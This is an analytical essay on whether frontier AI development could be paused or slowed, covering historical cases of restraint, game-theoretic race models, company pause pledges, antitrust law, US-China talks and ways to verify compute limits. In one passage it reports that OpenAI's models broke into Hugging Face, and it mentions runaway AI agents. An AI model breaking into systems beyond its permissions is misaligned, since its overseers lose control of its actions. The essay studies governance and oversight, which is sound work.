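The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then expanded its own weapons programme. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker, and the programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. The truth came out mainly because Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

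The Soviet leadership could have stopped its programme at any time but chose not to. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly cheating too. Neither country could check, so a false belief about the other side was enough to justify breaking the treaty. Maas still counts biological weapons as a partial case of restraint, because several programmes were slower or less effective than they might have been. The American government kept its promise to give up these weapons, but the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's founders, ran the world's largest programme for the treaty's first seventeen years.

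### Why some moratoria end and others become bans

The recombinant DNA moratorium ended within two years. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that could make the viruses behind influenza, SARS and MERS more dangerous, but in December 2017 it made them eligible for funding again under a new review process.

Other moratoria have become lasting bans. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months. Parliament then voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. The restrictions on human cloning have no end date, and no government seems eager to lift them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union broke that moratorium in 1961, but two years later all three signed a treaty, still in force, that bans tests in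 the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The moratoria that ended quickly were mostly about risks that scientists could measure, in fields whose researchers badly wanted to resume work. At Asilomar, participants could agree on which precautions would make an experiment safe enough, and then put those precautions in place. Some objections to cloning were moral, so no experiment could settle them. When Germany abandoned nuclear power, a large anti-nuclear movement had been campaigning for decades, and the country had other ways to generate electricity.

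A pause in AI development would have features of each kind. It would be hard to end on the basis of evidence, because nobody has an accepted test for showing that a highly capable model is safe. But some of the richest companies in the world would press governments to end it. A pause with a fixed end date would be more likely to expire before anyone had solved the safety problem, while a pause that lasted until someone proved AI safe might last indefinitely.

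### Comparing AI with the successful cases

Six conditions recur in these cases, though none of the cases met all of them.

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Partly met: few leading developers and one main source of advanced chips, but close followers |
| Visible facilities | Nuclear programmes | Partly met: large data centres are easy to see, research on methods is not |
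| Weak profits | Biological weapons, cloning | Not met: each new model can earn money |
| Public aversion | Cloning, gene-edited babies | Partly met: most Americans want slower progress, but many people use AI |
| Substitutes | Embryo testing, American protection of Taiwan and South Korea | Partly met: narrow tools could replace some uses |
| Shared fear | Asilomar | Partly met: many developers and scientists are afraid, governments less so |

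AI differs most from the successful cases in its profitability. Maas observed in 2022 that technologies are easier to abandon when they take a long time to build, might never pay off and earn nothing along the way. A half-finished atomic bomb is worthless to its owner, but an AI company can sell every model it builds on the way to a dangerous one. Maas added that restraint was easier when a single institution controlled the technology or when the public disliked it. He judged that all of these features were absent or weaker for AI. He also thought AI lacked many of the features that had made joint bans on weapons possible.

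Public aversion has grown since he wrote, as the 2026 polls show, and so has fear among AI developers. But competition and profits have also grown, so it is hard to say whether he would be more hopeful overall today.

The conditions are also less reliable than a table makes them look, because people usually draw up such lists by studying cases where restraint succeeded. The Soviet biological weapons programme promised no profit, most people found such weapons abhorrent, and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The programme went ahead anyway because leaders wanted it and could hide it. For a military technology, the ability to detect cheating may matter more than several of the other conditions combined.

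Most of the countries that abandoned nuclear weapons were not leading the race, which is another reason to doubt that the United States and China will hold back on AI. Most had a powerful protector or decided that the threat had passed. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all kept their weapons. The best exception is probably the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most defences against each other's missiles. The treaty lasted thirty years, although the Soviet Union violated it with a large radar station and the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty limited a technology that was expensive and might not have worked, whereas AI already works and makes money.

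Restraint may not require worldwide agreement if the leading countries are far enough ahead. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* observes that preventing a new invention is much easier than stopping an existing one from spreading. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but the vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. Frontier AI also depends on new inventions, but Chinese developers are less than a year behind, so restraint in the United States alone would not delay AI for as long as restrictions on Western medical research delay medical advances.

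These cases show that people do not build every useful technology. They are much weaker evidence that people will hold back from AI, because in none of them did leading rivals give up a technology that was already profitable, widely used and militarily valuable.

Better historical evidence could change that estimate. Researchers could take an old list of expected inventions, such as the hundred that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought very likely in 1967, and count how many proved feasible and valuable but went unbuilt because someone chose not to build them. That would show how often people forgo such technologies, which Maas's list does not.

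What AI developers and governments do next would be stronger evidence. Restraint would look more likely if the United States and China both accepted a limit that required a real sacrifice and kept to it for a year, or if a leading company held back a finished model while a rival released an equally good one. Restraint would look less likely if Anthropic dropped its 14-day waiting period as soon as a competitor moved ahead.

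## Whether competing companies and rival states would slow down together

A company or government that slows down gives its rivals a chance to get ahead, so its choice depends partly on what it expects them to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, offers two simple models of a race that lead to very different predictions about AI.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. An example is Grace's arms race without the risk of extinction, in which building still costs 1 unit and a side that builds alone still takes 10 from its rival. Each cell gives your result first and your rival's second:

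| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| You build | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to build superintelligence. If one holds back, the other gets 9 units by building instead of 0. If one builds, the other cuts its loss from 10 units to 1 by building too. Both therefore build and lose 1 unit each, though they would have lost nothing if both had held back. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them. Rivals who play many rounds can punish each other for cheating, but a race to superintelligence might have only one round.

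The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| You hunt hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here neither hunter gains by switching alone, whether both are hunting the stag or both are hunting hares, so both outcomes are stable. With these numbers, hunting the stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

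The political scientist Robert Jervis applied both models to arms competition in 1978, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is closer to the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, because the winner might lose control of what it built instead of enjoying its victory as the winner of an ordinary arms race would.

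### Carlsmith's example

In March 2026 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, gave an example in which a government thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual chance is 10%.

Carlsmith did not put values on the outcomes, but some invented ones make the logic easier to follow. Suppose the government values extinction at 0, a world led by itself at 100 and a world led by its rival at 40. If neither rushes, it expects something halfway between, worth 70. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning. The government's average results are then:

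| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | ½ × 50 + ½ × 16 = 33 |

This is a stag hunt. If the rival holds back, the government should too, because it gets 63 by holding back and 50 by rushing. It then doesn't need a treaty or a penalty to keep it from rushing. But if the rival rushes, the government should rush too.

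Joint restraint can fail if a government doubts the risk. With these values, a government does better by rushing alone than by joint restraint if it thinks its chance of causing extinction is below 37%. Suppose a sceptical government puts the risk of extinction at 5% whoever wins and 1% if neither side rushes. It would then value rushing alone at 95 and joint restraint at about 69. If it also thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it would value an open race at about 72, so it would refuse an agreement even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

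Restraint can also fail between governments that both take the risk seriously. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 16 + 47*q* on average and rushing is worth 33 + 17*q*. Holding back is better only if *q* is above about 57%. Two governments that each gave the other a 50% chance of holding back would both rush, although both would be better off if both held back. Carlsmith warns that saying rivals are certain to defect can make it come true.

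The choice also depends on how hostile the two sides are. If the government valued a world led by its rival at less than about 11, it would rush even if the rival held back, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. If it valued that world at 80, it would need to be only about 23% confident that the rival would hold back. Promises about how a winner would use its power could therefore make a slowdown easier. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models such promises by a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage. The state tries to convince its rival that it would not use the advantage against the rival's sovereignty, so that the rival does not attack first.

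Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which each side's attempt to build superintelligence adds its own risk of disaster. If both sides built it and their failures were independent, the chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. An open race would then be worth 14, less than the 16 from letting the rival rush alone, so each side should hold back regardless of what the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise allows for the possibility that winning does more harm than good, and examines when self-interest would lead two states to pause.

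Players in these models calculate correctly, but real ones may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Two players who always choose safety can expect about 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety scores higher once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. But the unsafe choice still scores more in every round, and players who fell behind took more risks. If companies behave similarly, the ones just behind the leader may be the hardest to restrain.

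### When one company stops

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each AI company may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In Carlsmith's example, that belief is the difference between 50% and 60%. The companies can't all be right that they are more careful than the others.

If a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor stopped for a year, the competitor would catch up after three months and the frontier would start moving again. The company would have delayed the frontier by three months and lost its lead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A company that was behind would not directly delay the frontier by stopping. It could still do some good by moving its staff to safety research that everyone could use, and by no longer producing methods for others to copy.

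In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic similarly argued that one developer stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the chance to deliberate. But it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would have to include several well-funded companies in more than one country, and they would need to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

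### Promises to stop and how they changed

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI decides whether a competitor qualifies, and it has never announced that one does.

From 2023 the leading companies published more detailed safety frameworks, which link a model's abilities to the precautions it needs. The promises to stop have since become more conditional:

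| Company | Early promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if models outgrew its safety measures | 2026: delay if it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is high |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model whose risk stayed "critical" despite safeguards | 2025: still stop at "critical" until safeguards are ready, but possibly relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones |
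| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development on hold, or add further checks, if a model neared a dangerous ability before protections were ready | 2025: similar, with a warning that one company's security measures achieve much less if others don't adopt them |

Anthropic made the largest change, rewriting its policy in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

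At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise a company that breaks the promise.

Few actual stops are on record. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training for two weeks, and Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining. Executives seem to have made both decisions, and neither company is known to have crossed a threshold that forced it to stop.

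The newer promises are weaker but probably more honest, since few people believed that a company would give up its place in the industry for good. A conditional promise also suits a stag hunt, where each side wants to hold back only if the others do. But if every company promises to stop once the others have, they can all keep their word without any of them stopping. One company has to stop first, or they all have to agree to stop together, and American law may forbid such an agreement.

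### What competition law forbids and might permit

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, outright and whatever the motive. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products.

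The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work until it has dealt with the danger, and others with similar models then do the same. Felstead's 2026 article compares several versions of this scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement between the companies, but one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market.

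A formal agreement among the companies carries the most legal risk, because the commitments, notices and penalties that would make it work are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove it existed.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, since most of the people they endanger are not the companies' customers. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and for damages of three times the harm.

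In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The heads of the other companies had publicly supported Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, but public support falls short of a contract. Public Citizen and others have also sued most of the same companies, accusing them of developing AI too fast.

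Companies have a few possible ways to cooperate legally. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body, similar to a medical or bar association, could forbid its members from building unsafe AI. There is a plausible argument that a court should weigh the benefits of such a rule instead of treating it as automatically illegal, though the court might still rule against it.

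Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that large AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations, because the regulations could keep challengers out (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrower exemption in a version of the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

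Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since industries have often used safety as an excuse to agree on rules that suit them. But a slowdown would also give smaller companies time to catch up with the leaders, which a cartel would be unlikely to want. Most of the competition experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted official guidance on what the existing law allows.

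A law requiring every company to slow down would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. They also wouldn't have to trust each other. California's SB 27 would work this way for the largest developers. American governments can therefore solve the problem of competition between American companies if they want to. Carlsmith is relatively hopeful about regulation inside a country for this reason, but much less hopeful about rival countries, which have no government above them.

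### How far the United States is ahead

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Amodei has similarly estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

For those who think the United States must stay ahead of China, the American lead limits how long the country could safely slow down alone. If the lead is seven months and China continues at its present speed, American companies that stop for six months will restart one month ahead, while a one-year stop will put them five months behind.

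The measured gap between American and Chinese models may differ from the time China would need to catch up. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year takes into account Chinese developers' reliance on American models. American companies also keep stronger models in-house, so comparisons of released models may understate their lead. Theft could suddenly shorten that lead.

Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead over China with export controls on chips. But Carlsmith points out that if everyone races to get a lead big enough to let them slow down later, nobody may end up with much of one. To Beijing, a plan that begins by cutting off China's chips and leaves China out of the first round of coordination also looks like an attempt to win. That would lower China's confidence in American restraint, and in a stag hunt each side will cooperate only if it is confident enough that the other will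 too.

Even a joint slowdown by the United States and China would not last indefinitely without other countries. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the leaders stopped advancing, a developer with a tenth of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working on them. The two countries could still gain a few years before they had to bring in, or stop, everyone else.

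### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the Trump administration announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help a government under attack from runaway AI agents find out quickly whether the other side had sent them.

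Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the talks differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement.

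None of these commitments would limit how fast either country develops AI. They are easy to make, because neither government wants to lose control of its own weapons. But they make it harder to argue that the two countries cannot discuss the subject at all.

Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI safe and controllable much more than about slowing it down. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A month later, the government published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. The government is also wary of rules written by the United States.

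Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. In March 2024 he and other Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

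These scientists don't make policy, just as Yoshua Bengio doesn't in Canada. Their statements show that experts in China fear many of the same dangers, but not how large the Politburo thinks the risk is. In Carlsmith's game, whether China would want a deal depends on that estimate. It is also uncertain how large Washington thinks the risk is. In September, Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as coming from "negative forces".

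Even governments that wanted to cooperate would find it harder than companies within one country to submit to inspection without revealing their methods to a rival. An American regulator can examine two companies' secret methods without passing them from one to the other. Carlsmith doubts that the United States would trust an international body with Chinese staff to do the same, or that China would trust one with American staff. If such a body had to approve each new model, the leading country might have to give up its lead in methods to get permission to continue. A complete stop avoids this problem because nobody has to submit plans for approval, but the problem returns when the countries want to start again.

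### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Britain plans to use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

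As described so far, the compact would steer AI development without slowing it. Disclosure and independent checks would still help with a later slowdown, because a government that knows what its rivals are building has less reason to assume the worst. The G20 usually works by consensus, so any member could weaken the text. The G20's declarations are also not legally binding. Britain is likely to seek international principles before it passes its own AI law.

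### What would settle the question

Each side learns very little from a statement that both want safe AI, since a government planning to cheat would say the same thing. A signal is more informative if sending it would hurt a cheating government more than an honest one. *Demonstrating Restraint* adapts the work of the political scientist James Fearon, who distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can spend something it will not get back, or it can tie its hands so that it would be worse off if it later broke its word.

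There is a precedent from the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and surface ships, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. The example suggests that rivals can act quickly, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and both leaders already wanted fewer such weapons. Nobody inspected the results, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its commitments.

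The United States could leave a large new AI data centre idle for three months and invite Chinese inspectors to confirm it. China could respond by idling one of its own or by withholding the weights of its best model. If it did, and both countries then accepted a second, more expensive step, that would be much better evidence that they would slow down together than any summit statement. If China used the three months to catch up, that would strengthen the case that it would keep going.

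The first step would have to be clearly deliberate. If an American pause coincided with a chip shortage or a model that was not ready, neither the pause nor China's failure to match it would prove much about whether the two countries would slow down together.

Companies offer an earlier and easier test of whether rivals will slow down together. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to host outside evaluators within hours, but that promise required little sacrifice from either company. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small but real sacrifice. If OpenAI and Google adopt the same rule, and all three keep to it when one of them has a much better model ready, the stag hunt will describe American AI companies better than the prisoner's dilemma does. If Anthropic is still the only one waiting after a year, only a law is likely to slow them all.

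## Whether a halt or slowdown could be checked and enforced

Governments that agreed to slow AI development would still have to catch anyone who cheated. Most plans for doing so start with chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations paper by scientific advisers, gives two main reasons: training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, and computing on that scale is hard to hide.

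Much the same checks would work for a halt, a slowdown or steering. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a government that wants to slow training or require particular safety methods must first be able to see who is training what.

### The chip supply chain

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and halt production if they lost track of any. Nobody could secretly build a rival factory at present, because the process is too large and complex.

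Large data centres are also easy to see, because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, the power used by 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. This is a serious gap because 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in roughly four months, a hundred times the limit for a training run in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. That estimate uses the efficiency they assume for the agreement's 16-chip limit.

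Governments would therefore depend heavily on sales records and informants to find the chips already in use. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. It has matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Governments with customs data and spies could do much better.

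Koopmanschap and Barten think that if dangerous models needed less compute, inspectors could still control new chips and chips in monitored buildings. The search for hidden chips would fail first, because a small site looks like any other building.

### What inspectors could check

A monitoring system would begin with a register of each chip's owner and location. Factories would enter new chips as they made them, and owners would have to declare the chips they already had.

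To check a halt or slowdown, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone moved them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours, in which an auditor tells data centre staff where to point the camera. Governments could try these methods on export controls before relying on them for a treaty.

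A chip could also help prove its location. Servers in known places would send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another computer answer for it. Chips would first need better protection against tampering.

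Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they are used for. They could ask each data centre's operator for a log of its work and check that the unexplained chip time was too little for a banned training run. The larger the data centre, the more complete its log would have to be. Under the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a banned run would take one H100 about 11,700 days. If the log for a data centre with 1,000 H100s left 1% of a year's chip time unexplained, that would be 3,650 chip-days, less than a third of a banned run. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the same 1% would be enough for three banned runs.

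Inspectors could check a log by rerunning a sample of the recorded work and comparing the results. No company would want to hand its code to a rival country, so the reruns would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes building such a data centre, along with simple monitoring devices for ordinary ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, so that inspectors would have raw evidence to compare with the log.

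Inspectors could also make large training runs difficult by requiring slow connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips used to answer users' questions mostly send out short texts. A data centre could, for example, divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

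| Check | Ready to use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of new chips | Technically, yes | Misses chips that factories have already sold |
| Inspections and cameras | Yes | Owners must let inspectors in |
| Location checks by the chip | Not against a determined state | Someone could steal the chip's key |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Nearly | Better methods may let distant chips train together |
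| Rerunning logged work | No | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processors that watch each chip | No | Nobody has proved that they can resist a state |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that a cheater who defeated one would still have to get past the others. Many of the proposed devices do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack.

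In the meantime, inspectors could make up for missing technology with more access. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, they could cut the power and make sure it stayed off. This would be reliable, but it would also prevent anyone from using those chips for chatbots or medical research.

### Why better methods weaken a compute limit

Better methods would weaken even a perfectly enforced limit on compute. Suppose the leading developers stop and a smaller developer continues. If the compute needed for a given performance halves at a steady rate, then

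months to catch up = halving time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, the figure Carlsmith cites, a developer with 10% of the leader's compute would reach the level at which the leader halted in about 27 months (3.32 halvings). A developer with 1% would take about 53 months (6.64 halvings).

The 8-month figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Most newer estimates show faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the cost of running models, found a threefold gain.

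In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho raised his best guess to tenfold a year, which now includes the stages of training after pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but forecast about 20-fold for the following year.

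| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 53 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months |

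These estimates are uncertain. Ho's 80% range runs from twofold to 50-fold a year, so a developer with 10% of the compute would take between 7 and 40 months to catch up.

The sum may also overstate how much small developers gain from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. In one of the paper's comparisons, newer methods were 6 times as efficient in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case where capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing. But Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute,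 probably because of better data.

Some of that data comes from stronger models. A small developer can train its model on the answers of a leading one, a shortcut called distillation. If the leading models stopped improving but stayed in use, distillation would help the developer catch up with them, but would help it much less to surpass them.

A limit on compute would have to fall over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts lower it whenever a new model matches an older one's test scores with less compute. Each reduction would bring more and smaller clusters under inspection, eventually including equipment that ordinary people own.

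Slowing research would help more. If methods improved at a fifth of Ho's best-guess rate, the catch-up times would rise from 12 and 24 months to 5 and 10 years.

### Checking a ban on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and leaves open what the ban should cover. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would by itself cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law; finding those who don't is harder.

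Experiments on new methods can be very small. About half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100 chips' worth of computing power to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Proving that an idea works at large scale takes far more chips, so it is easier to detect. Few people, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, can do this work.

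Scher would rely most on whistleblowers and ordinary spying to uncover secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, search premises with a warrant from an international judge, and run sting operations. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, but none has used that right.

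Companies that admit to having the necessary skills and chips would be easier to watch. Auditors could work on site full time, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI software could read a company's code and research notes and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Inspectors could also review the code for training runs in monitored data centres. A secret group might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it used the method on a large monitored cluster.

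The measures differ greatly in how much they intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. A whistleblower hotline hardly affects them, but monitoring software on researchers' computers, bans on personal phones at work and official review before publication would change the way many computer scientists work. Scher acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed for high confidence that no illicit project existed would be "extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than monitoring chips.

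Secret data centres are the biggest weakness in Scher's scheme, especially once AI models can do the research. A secret project would then need only chips, a copy of a capable model and hardly any human experts, so there would be few people to interview or to report it. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. No government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

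Barnett therefore treats creating a dangerous model or discovering better methods as almost impossible to reverse, but a country that refuses inspections can later allow them.

### Why agreements weaken as compute grows

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two rival countries would find it worthwhile to keep a pause. In the model, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, and 1 if the other country finds out and restarts its own programme. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32%.

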